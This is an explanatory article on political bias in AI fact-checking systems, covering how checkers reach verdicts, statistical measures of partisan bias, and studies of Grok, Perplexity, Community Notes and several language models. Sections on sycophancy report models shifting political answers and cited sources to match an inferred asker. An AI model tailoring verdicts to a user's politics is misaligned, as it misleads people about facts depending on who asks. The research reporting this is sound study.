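# Political and institutional bias in AI systems that judge factual disputes

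## How AI systems check claims and what counts as bias

An AI fact-checker is any AI system that someone asks to judge whether a claim is true, whether or not it was built for that. Nearly all current AI fact-checkers run on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and assess text. They answer with a verdict, which is a label such as "true", "false" or "not enough evidence", and usually add a few sentences of explanation. ChatGPT acts as an AI fact-checker when a user pastes in a politician's statement and asks whether it is right. So does Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside the social network X, when a user tags it under a post to ask whether the post is true.

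Many of the claims people bring to these systems divide political parties, accuse a company or a ministry of wrongdoing, or set one government's account against another's. It is hard to test whether the systems handle such claims evenly, because neither lopsided nor balanced results show whether a checker is fair. Other researchers ask models for their political opinions, on taxes or abortion for instance, but a lean in a model's opinions does not establish a lean in its verdicts, or vice versa.

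### From claim to verdict

*ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a small automatic fact-checker built on Qwen3-4B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and illustrates it with the claim "Joe Biden voted for the Iraq War". Critics on both the left and the right have used this claim against Biden. In October 2002 Biden, then a senator, voted for the resolution that authorised President George W. Bush to use force against Iraq. He later said he had meant to give Bush more leverage to get weapons inspectors into the country, not to endorse the invasion of March 2003.

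A checker must first determine what the sentence asserts. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) treats this step as decomposition, in which the model splits a complex claim into sub-claims that the system can check one at a time. Here the sub-claims might be "Congress voted on a resolution about Iraq", "Biden voted yes" and "a yes was a vote for war". The system can check the first two against the roll call, but the third is a matter of interpretation, and a system that drops it will reach a more clear-cut verdict.

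The next step is retrieval, in which the system searches for documents and adds them to what the model reads. Without retrieval, a model has only what it learned in training. In *ClaimCheck*, the model writes search queries, collects articles and summarises what each contains about the claim. It can search again if the summaries leave a gap. Some systems also look for an existing fact-check before gathering evidence themselves. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes this order in CheckThat!, a research competition in automated fact-checking: pick out claims worth checking, look for earlier fact-checks, gather evidence, verify, and explain.

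The search might turn up the Senate's roll call, a newspaper report from 2002, Biden's own later account and a campaign advert. The software may have no explicit ranking of these sources. The model reads them together with the claim and its sub-claims, and writes a justification and a verdict. Any preference for official records over campaign material comes from the model's training and the operator's instructions, which makes this step the hardest to inspect from outside.

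The verdict also depends on which labels are available. If the only labels were "true" and "false", most checkers would call the Biden claim true. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, uses six labels running from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and on that scale a careful checker might well prefer "Mostly True". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, dating from 2024 and early 2025. It used PolitiFact's scale and added a seventh option, "Not Enough Information", which let the models abstain, meaning they could decline to call a claim true or false.

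Live systems also have to decide when to abstain. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI fact-checker on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and the platform, judged whether the evidence was sufficient to justify a correction, and if so, wrote one and put it through a quality filter. A checker that abstained more readily on one party's false claims would favor that party, even if it never called a false claim true.

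The last step is to explain the verdict. In the 2026 CheckThat! task, entrants received a claim, a set of sources and a professional fact-checker's verdict, and had to generate a fact-checking article. The DS@GT team gave the model the verdict so that it wrote towards a known conclusion. This is sensible for drafting articles, but it means that a model can produce a fluent, cited justification for a verdict it did not reach. A persuasive explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a checker arrived at its answer.

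### Where people use them

Surveys give quite different figures for how many US adults use chatbots to check claims, depending on the question. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Of that 8%, 71% were checking things they had heard or read elsewhere, according to the local news site FingerLakes1.com (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). That is between 5% and 6% of all adults, though the subgroup was small (427 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 points). The polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 US adults a broader question in March 2026, and 24% said they used chatbots to fact-check something they had seen online or heard from someone (*Views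 on AI in elections*, 2026).

Few Americans start with a chatbot when they want to check news about the midterms. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), based on a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August, found that 4% do, while 37% start with an internet search. Only 9% said that verification by an AI bot would make them very or extremely likely to consider information factual, compared with 49% for verification by scientists.

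On X, users ask AI bots to check claims in public. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million fact-checking requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on the platform, March to May 2025. About 18% asked the bot to verify something, and 38% concerned politics. Grok's median reply took 2.68 minutes, while the median wait for a crowd-approved correction was 21 hours on posts that eventually got one. But the median Grok reply had only 44 views, so its main reader was usually the person who asked.

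AI has gone furthest into moderation through Community Notes, X's system for attaching short sourced corrections to misleading posts. Contributors propose notes and rate each other's, and X displays a note only if contributors whose ratings usually differ agree that it is helpful. Some contributors have been AI systems since September 2025. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts up to March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. X displayed 18% of the AI notes, more than double the rate for human notes. AI use then grew quickly, and eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

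*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) stresses that people still decide which notes appear, whether a person or an AI wrote them. X also runs a mixed version, in which a language model drafts a note after someone flags a post and human contributors rate the draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies this version. Complaint handling poses much the same problem, since someone has to decide whether a customer's or citizen's account of events is credible. Published figures on how often AI makes that decision are hard to find.

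### Three measures of bias

To find out whether an AI checker favours a party, researchers can count how often it calls each party's claims false. They can also compare its error rates for each party by scoring it against reference verdicts, which are human judgements, usually made by professional fact-checkers. Or they can run a substitution test, in which they change one feature of a claim, such as a name or a loaded word, and see whether the verdict changes. These measures can give different results for the same checker.

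In a hypothetical example, parties A and B each make 100 claims, of which 50 of A's and 30 of B's are false. Their base rates of false claims are therefore 50% and 30%. The checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones (its false-alarm rate), whichever party made them, so it flags 45 of A's claims and 31 of B's. A newspaper could truthfully report that the checker flags A's claims about 45% more often than B's, even though it applies the same standard to both parties.

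If the false-alarm rate rises to 24% for A alone, the checker flags 52 of A's claims, including seven true statements that it would have passed at the 10% rate.

| | False claims | Caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party B | 30 of 100 | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Party A, same error rates as B | 50 of 100 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Party A, false-alarm rate of 24% | 50 of 100 | 40 | 12 | 52 |

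Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell whether the checker is fair. If f of a party's 100 claims are false, the even-handed checker flags 0.8f + 0.1(100 − f) = 10 + 0.7f of them, which is 52 when f = 60. So 52 flags against A could mean that A made 50 false claims and the checker is unfair, or that A made 60 and the checker is fair. Equal counts can also come from a checker that favors A. With the same 10% false-alarm rate for both parties, it would flag 31 claims from each if it caught only 26 of A's 50 false claims, or 52%, but 80% of B's.

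Li and Bakker encountered a similar problem that was not partisan. X publicly displayed 13% of their AI writer's notes, compared with 18% of human notes. But X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, so the AI notes tended to arrive late. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

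Comparing error rates avoids the base-rate problem but requires a reference verdict for every claim. The result also depends on which error rate a study uses. In the even-handed case above, 5 of the 45 flags on A are mistakes (about 11%), compared with 7 of the 31 flags on B (about 23%). B's supporters can fairly say that a flag on their side is twice as likely to be wrong, even though true claims from both parties are equally likely to be flagged. When base rates differ, a checker that makes mistakes cannot in general equalise both rates, so a study has to state which one it means by fairness. The case against the unfair checker rests entirely on seven claims, so serious tests need far more than a hundred claims per side.

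How researchers treat labels can also change the result. To compute a false-alarm rate on PolitiFact's scale, they have to decide where "Half True" belongs, and if one party makes more half-true claims, the decision shifts that party's base rate of false claims. DeVerna and colleagues left "Not Enough Information" out of their main accuracy score because no PolitiFact verdict corresponds to it, and analysed it separately. A study of party bias that discarded abstentions would miss a checker that abstains more often on one party's claims.

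A substitution test changes one feature of a claim, such as the speaker's party, and checks whether the verdict changes. It can detect bias even when the correct verdict is unknown. If a system rates "Joe Biden voted for the Iraq War" as "true" when a Democratic rival says it and "misleading" when a Republican does, the speaker's party has affected the verdict. The test fits common practice, since researchers such as DeVerna and colleagues give models the name of whoever made each claim. The substitution must not change the facts that determine the verdict. Replacing Biden with a senator who voted against the war would justify a different verdict, and so could changing the speaker of a claim that contains "we" or "my record". The test also detects only the effect of the feature the researcher varies, so a system could give the same verdict for every party and still rely on partisan websites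 for its evidence.

A test that swaps names must also be repeated, because some checkers give different answers to the same question. During the Israel–Iran war in June 2025, X users repeatedly asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) collected replies that placed it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and others that attributed the damage to a Houthi missile strike on Israel's Ben Gurion Airport. When a checker is that inconsistent, a single verdict that changes with the name is not evidence of bias. The researcher has to submit each version many times and compare how often each verdict comes up.

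### When the reference verdict is in dispute

Professional fact-checkers do not always agree. On a sample of 100 posts from X, Renault and colleagues found that human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The Grok bot agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, which is far below 100% but only moderately below the rate among humans. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's API did better than the public bot, and their agreement with the humans did not differ significantly from the humans' agreement with each other. Near that level, a mismatch between an AI verdict and a reference verdict may come from an error by the AI, an error by the human, or a reasonable difference in interpretation like the one over Biden's vote.

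Random disagreement among humans mostly makes the measurement less precise, but a shared bias is worse. If the fact-checkers who supply the reference verdicts are too hard on party A, an AI that copies them will show no gap in error rates, and an AI that judges A correctly will look biased towards it. The selection of claims is another problem. DeVerna and colleagues drew on an archive of 24,611 claims that PolitiFact's journalists thought worth checking, so the share of false claims among a party's entries may not reflect how often the party makes false claims overall.

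Researchers can restrict a test to claims on which several fact-checking organisations agree, though that excludes the contested cases where bias would matter most. They can also ask a politically mixed public for ratings. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings of AI and human notes and found that raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes on a 100-point helpfulness scale. The difference was similar among left-leaning raters but only about one point among right-leaning ones. Such ratings are useful evidence of acceptance across party lines, but they cannot replace a reference verdict, because a note can strike everyone as helpful and still be wrong.

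A checker's trust in official bodies is weak evidence of bias, though some accusations of bias rest on nothing else. Suppose a statistics office is right about unemployment 95% of the time and a certain commentator 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and they now disagree on a point where exactly one of them is right. The chance of the office being right and the commentator wrong is 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. The chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.60, or 0.03. The odds that the office is right are therefore 38 to 3, or about 93%, and a checker that treated the two as equally credible would be ignoring their track records. Trust becomes bias when the checker trusts a source more than its record justifies. A government's good unemployment figures are not a reason to believe its denial that a minister took bribes, or to ignore a leaked document that contradicts the denial.

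Public trust in a source is a poor guide to whether an AI checker is biased in relying on it. According to AP-NORC, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in what federal agencies report about the government rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. A checker that relied on those agencies equally in both years would have been much closer to Democratic opinion in 2024 and a little closer to Republican opinion in 2026. Judging whether its reliance was justified in either year would require checking how often the agencies were right.

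## Whether claims from the left and the right get different verdicts

In 2025, Grok and Perplexity both called X posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, according to *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of 1.67 million requests to the two AI fact-checkers. This gap in raw counts does not by itself establish bias.

### The gap between Republican and Democratic posts on X

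Users who ask Grok for a fact-check are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite is true of Perplexity. But Democrats and Republicans both ask more often about posts by Republicans than about posts by Democrats.

The simplest innocent explanation for the gap is that Republican-leaning accounts post more false claims. Renault and colleagues point out that earlier work with professional fact-checkers and with crowds of raters found the same pattern, as one would expect if this were true. The fact that Grok shows the gap also lends the explanation some support. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an "anti-woke" chatbot, so its developer had no evident wish to be hard on Republicans.

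Finding the gap in both bots adds less support than it seems to, because they may share sources. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, tracked the posts that users most often send to Grok and found that the bot still relies on sources Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. If Perplexity relies on much the same sources, any slant in them would affect both bots, and the second bot's results would add little. The two bots also often disagree. On posts that both rated, their ratings matched only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one bot called the post true and the other called it false. A breakdown of that 13.6% by party would be useful, because if Grok were more lenient than Perplexity on Republican posts and stricter on Democratic posts, at least one of them would probably be applying a double standard.

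Users also choose which posts the bots check, and that choice alone can create a gap in verdicts. Suppose each side's accounts publish a total of 1,000 checkable posts, of which 100 are false. Users question 60 true posts from each side, but they question 40 of the false Republican posts and only 20 of the false Democratic ones, perhaps because the Republican falsehoods spread further. A checker that made no mistakes would call 40% of the questioned Republican posts false (40 of 100) and 25% of the questioned Democratic posts (20 of 80), although both sides published falsehoods at the same rate. Selection can also hide a gap. If opponents challenged another 100 true Republican posts out of hostility, the Republican figure would drop to 20%.

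Hostile or joking requests are common. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, used a language model to sort a 10% sample of verification requests made to Grok in January and February 2026. The model classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts and called 51.4% of them true, so users were not simply picking out falsehoods. Excluding the insincere requests raised that share only to 53.2%. Such requests therefore have little effect on the overall share of true verdicts, though they could still distort the figures for one party.

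Crowd-based counts have their own selection problem. *Request a Note* (2025) found partisan asymmetries between the posts that X users asked Community Notes contributors to correct and the posts that received notes.

Slanted reference verdicts are the hardest explanation to rule out, because most of the evidence for different base rates is itself made up of reference verdicts. If professional fact-checkers are too hard on Republicans, their figures overstate how often Republicans make false claims. Crowd ratings help somewhat, because a crowd need not share any slant that journalists have.

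The bots agreed with human fact-checkers only somewhat less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other, but this doesn't show whether the bots treat both parties equally. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study by Renault and colleagues, with 188 posts and three hired professionals, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. These percentages pool both parties, so a checker whose mistakes fall mainly on Republicans can have the same overall score as one whose mistakes fall evenly.

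A direct test would compare false-alarm rates by party, but it would need more posts. If half of the 188 posts were true and those were split evenly between the parties, each party would have 47 true posts. Suppose the checker wrongly flagged 10% of one party's true posts and 24% of the other's. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would miss that difference slightly more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 110 true posts per party.

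Archives of professional fact-checks contain few true claims. Wack and Warren cite a count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts were "True" or "Mostly True". At that rate, finding 110 true claims per party would require searching roughly 1,000 claims per party.

### Rewording a claim without changing its facts

A substitution test avoids the base-rate problem because it compares each claim only with an altered copy of itself. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) built such a test from German claims, using euphemisms and dysphemisms, which are softer and harsher words for the same thing. In politics, these words are often associated with one side. For example, "person seeking protection" sounds left-wing and "economic refugee" right-wing, though both might describe the same person.

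The team started with 126 loaded terms from theses, articles and Wikipedia, and used GPT-4o mini to generate 450 more along with their counterparts. They then searched three collections of German text for sentences containing one of the words: fact-checked claims, tweets labelled real or fake, and articles from news outlets with a reputation for neutrality. In each sentence they swapped the word for its counterpart. Here is how one pair comes out in English:

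- Original: "Climate change is real."
- Reworded: "The climate crisis is real."

Two annotators removed the pairs in which the swap changed the facts. For example, they rejected replacing "social assistance" with "Hartz IV" because Hartz IV was only one kind of social assistance. They kept 930 of the 3,677 pairs, 577 built on true claims and 353 on false ones. Five annotators then marked whether each swap moved the wording to the left, to the right or neither way. They also marked whether either word was judgmental, meaning that it carried an opinion, such as "Dreckschleudern" ("dirt slingers") for coal power plants.

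Six models judged both versions of each claim three times and had to answer "True" or "False". They were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, Mixtral 8x22B from the French company Mistral, DeepSeek R1, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The team analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a claim raises or lowers the odds of a "true" verdict. This let them separate the effect of judgmental wording from that of political direction.

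Judgmental wording made all six models more likely to call a claim false, and the effect was statistically significant in 32 of the 33 combinations of model, prompt and topic area. Political direction was significant in only six of the 33, which came from three models. Llama 4 Maverick favoured left-leaning wording, while o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic ones. Llama 3.3 70B favoured left-leaning wording overall. For that model, moving the wording one step to the right would lower a claim's chance of a "true" verdict from 50% to about 44%. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 33 tests at a 2.5% threshold. Six is more than that, but the tests share data, so the evidence for a political effect is modest.

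Jakob and colleagues also instructed the models to evaluate each claim objectively and without political interpretation, but this did not reduce the bias. With the instruction, Llama 3.3 70B favoured right-leaning wording on economic claims, and Llama 4 Maverick failed to give a valid answer 92% of the time. The team thought Maverick's refusals might reflect caution, but a model that abstains this often is not much use for fact-checking.

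The result about judgmental words depends on annotation rules that treated two claims as factually equivalent if the only difference was an added judgmental modifier. The rules give the example of "government" and "puppet government", but a puppet government is one that somebody else controls, so a model may be right to accept a claim about a government and reject the same claim about a puppet government. If many of the 930 pairs are like this, part of the effect is not bias.

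The weak result for political direction also needs caution, because the annotators often disagreed about which way a swap leaned, and noisy labels make a real effect harder to detect. All five annotators scored as libertarian on a political questionnaire, and most scored as economically left-wing. Jakob and colleagues say they have not shown that the models are free of political bias.

Some of the largest differences in the study were unrelated to politics. On the original wording, GPT-4o mini's average rating was 0.76 and o4-mini's was 0.27, where 1 means always "true". The share of claims that were actually true was 62%. The choice between those two models would matter far more to someone checking a claim than the political slant of its wording.

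*PolBiX* also suggests another way the gap on X could arise. If one party's supporters use more name-calling, a checker that is more likely to rate claims false when they contain judgmental words will call more of those supporters' true claims false, even if it does not take party into account. The difference in false-alarm rates would be real, but a substitution test that changed only the speaker's party would not detect it.

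### Opinions and verdicts

Much of the public argument about AI and politics concerns chatbots' opinions, where the lean is easier to find. For the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen policy questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

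OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 7% of its answers and presented both sides in the other 93%.

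Thirty words leave room for little more than one argument, and the academic study that supplied the questions had allowed longer answers. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. But Schaul asked each model each question five times and found that the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance variation between replies.

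None of this shows whether GPT-5.5 would wrongly reject a Republican's claim about unemployment. Among other changes, GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, but there is no reference verdict on whether the United States should do that. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on the original study, told the Post that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts.

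A good score also depends on different qualities. Gemini offered arguments for and against using the US military to conquer territory for resources, but a fact-checker that treated a false claim this way would be failing at its job. The Decoder also notes that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with the scientific consensus, so an accurate answer on those topics could count as left-leaning.

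Other measures of political lean have the same limitation. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that models give left-leaning politicians more positive sentiment scores than far-right ones, but those scores measure tone rather than how models judge factual claims. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, but a model that won't give its opinion on abortion may still judge claims about abortion unfairly.

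Two of the models in *PolBiX* have also had their political opinions tested. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, April 2026) gave six models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a political scale. On a range from −2 (left) to +2 (right), DeepSeek R1 scored −1.23, tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the furthest left, and Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.42, the closest to the centre. Yet in *PolBiX* the political direction of the wording had no significant effect on R1's verdicts, while Maverick was the clearest case of a left-leaning checker. This is the reverse of what one would expect if a model's opinions determined its verdicts, though the comparison covers only two models and the tests were in different languages.

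### What a model assumes about the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel ran their questionnaires to challenge the method. Language models tend to give people the answers they seem to want, which is known as sycophancy. A bare multiple-choice question about gun control looks like the work of a researcher. If the model associates researchers with liberal views, it may give a liberal answer partly to match them. The audit then records that answer as the model's own politics.

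To test whether models adjust their answers to the person asking, researchers took the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans and changed only the sentence before each question. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions, depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. An introduction from a university researcher who studies AI changed the result by no more than five percentage points, which is consistent with the models assuming such an asker when given no introduction.

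The models' guesses about what askers want to hear also suggest that they treat an unidentified asker more like a progressive Democrat than a conservative Republican. For the 30 most partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel had each model name the answer that the asker wanted to hear before giving its own. The models picked the answer that Democrats favour 75% of the time when the asker gave no introduction, compared with 87% for the progressive Democrat and 19% for the conservative Republican. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies.

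So a model's stated opinions depend heavily on who appears to be asking. It is less clear how much of the usual left lean comes from models inferring who the auditor is. Törnberg and Schimmel stress that the models' overall distribution of answers shifted about eight times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one. But a model whose answers already match the Democratic side on three questions in four has much more room to move right than left. They also found that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. That figure rests on six models, and some correlation would appear anyway because the shift is measured from the starting position.

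A smaller test in the same paper counts against the strongest version of the objection. It presented the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree filling one in, or a student doing civics homework. The first two moved the answers to the right by about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions, and the student made almost no difference. The left lean therefore hardly changed even when the asker was not a professional auditor. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under the usual prompts and that they have not shown it would vanish under a neutral one. Topic and prompt wording can also affect an audit, and *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which the measured lean varied with both.

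An AI fact-checker could give two people different verdicts on the same claim depending on their politics. Researchers could test this by stating the user's politics before each claim. There is already some evidence that the cited sources change, since *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that AI agents cited more right-leaning articles for users identified as Republican.

On X, though, sycophancy is a poor explanation for Grok's harsher ratings of Republican posts. People who ask Grok for fact-checks are disproportionately Republican, so a sycophantic bot would presumably rate Republican posts less harshly. Perplexity's askers lean Democratic, so sycophancy could widen the gap between its ratings of Republican and Democratic posts.

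### How verdicts change what readers believe

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses differed by party when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

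In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The version they tested labelled only 15% of true headlines as true.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, built two deliberately partisan fact-checkers on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones and was told to convey left-leaning principles. The other searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart and was told to convey right-leaning principles. Both had to cite a fact-checking source such as Snopes where possible.

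In the first experiment, 412 people rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false. They then used one bot on four headlines and the other bot on the remaining four, and rated each headline again. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight.

Both bots labelled most headlines correctly despite their partisan set-up. Across the two experiments, the left-leaning bot was right on 88–91% of true headlines and 90–91% of false ones, and the right-leaning bot on 80–86% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones. The requirement to consult fact-checkers probably helped both. These figures combine headlines that suit Democrats with headlines that suit Republicans, so they do not show whether each bot's mistakes favoured its own side.

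Readers' trust changed a lot in response to the verdicts, including the wrong ones. The table gives the average change on a five-point scale.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Assigned both bots | Chose one bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

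A wrong "false" verdict lowered trust in a true headline by about a full point, roughly as much as a correct "true" verdict raised it. The figures from the first experiment allow a rough estimate of the effect of unequal false-alarm rates, assuming a checker that always answers "true" or "false". If the checker wrongly flags 10% of a party's true claims, trust in those claims rises by 0.74 points on average. If it wrongly flags 24%, trust rises by only 0.48 points, about a third less.

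A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments and in true headlines in the first. A checker that gave this verdict more often to one party's true claims could therefore harm that party without calling a true claim false.

He and colleagues found that the bot's perceived politics made little difference. It mattered mainly in the first experiment, and only for true headlines that were politically distant from the reader. Trust in these headlines rose less when the reader saw the bot as politically distant too than when the reader saw it as moderate.

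Politics had much more influence on which bot people chose. In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates picked the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, which was slightly less accurate. Users of Grok and Perplexity on X divide in a similar way.

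## Which sources AI fact-checkers find and cite

He, Horne and Nevo made their two fact-checking bots partisan partly by giving them different lists of outlets to use. An ordinary AI fact-checker has no such list, but it still reads only a handful of pages before deciding how far to trust each one. Its search terms, the search engine's ranking and the model's choice among the results determine which pages it reads.

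### How a search can slant a verdict

To check whether Joe Biden voted for the Iraq War, a model might search for "Senate roll call Iraq resolution 2002" or for "Biden Iraq War lie". The first search will probably lead to an official record, and the second to commentary by people who have already made up their minds. The search engine then ranks the pages it can read, so a free party website may appear above a newspaper investigation behind a paywall. Finally, the model opens a few results and cites some of them.

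Unequal evidence can produce unequal error rates even if the model weighs every page fairly. Suppose parties A and B each make 100 false claims, and journalists have published rebuttals of 90 of A's and 60 of B's. A checker that calls a claim false only when it finds a rebuttal will catch 90 of A's false claims and 60 of B's. Better reasoning by the model would not remove this bias, which would come from what journalists chose to investigate.

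The wording of a question changes which sources chatbots cite. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested chatbots on US election questions. They cited mostly government sources for generic questions and mostly news media for adversarial ones, which try to provoke a bad answer. But ISD found no clear link between the mix of sources and accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did about equally well with very different citations, so different sources do not necessarily mean different verdicts.

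Models also search differently when asked the same question. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models one open-ended question about each of the 35 US Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini hardly searched for polls. Around a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' campaign sites, both of which Claude almost never cited. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources.

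A party can gain an advantage in AI answers when its publications are free to read. Miyazaki and Hall asked five models to recommend parties to simulated voters in Japan's lower-house election of February 2026. For voters with left-leaning views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held identical positions on the relevant issues. The party's website and newspaper are free to read and were among the sources the models cited most. The models also frequently misclassified the party newspaper as independent journalism. The experiment tested recommendations, but the same error would be serious in a fact-check because the model would be treating the party's own account as independent confirmation.

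### How much search improves accuracy

DeVerna and colleagues measured the effect of search by testing 15 models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. Some models relied only on their training, while others could reason through a claim before answering or search the web. The team then retested every model with curated evidence, the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles.

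The team scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of the F1 scores for PolitiFact's six labels. The F1 score for a label is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct, and R is the share of claims that should have received the label and did. The table gives results for seven of the models. The curated tests it covers used six summaries per claim. OpenAI's results in the web-search columns come from separate search versions of the same models.

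| Model | No search | Web search | Curated summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

When GPT-4o relied on stored knowledge without search, it matched PolitiFact's exact label on 27% of claims, fewer than the 31% that a program always answering "False" would have matched. Exact matching is a strict test, though, because "Mostly False" counts as wrong when PolitiFact chose "False". DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3, a much weaker model, reached nearly 70% accuracy when the only labels were true and false.

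Reasoning raised the scores of the models it helped by just 0.06 on average, and Gemini's reasoning model did slightly worse than its standard counterpart. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of both Gemini models, which almost never cited anything. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the Thinking version never gave one.

Some of GPT-4o's improvement came from looking up the answer. Its search version gave at least one link in 3,932 fact-checks, and in 2,814 of those (72%) it linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. That is a sensible way to check an old claim, but it doesn't show how much search helps with a claim that no one has checked. Search tools have also changed a great deal since these models came out.

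### Why the cited sources lean left

The GPT search models cited PolitiFact most often, with FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN also near the top. NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites for reliability, rated nearly 99% of the cited sources generally credible, according to Stanford's research summary, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Overall, the sources also leaned left, even after the team removed PolitiFact.

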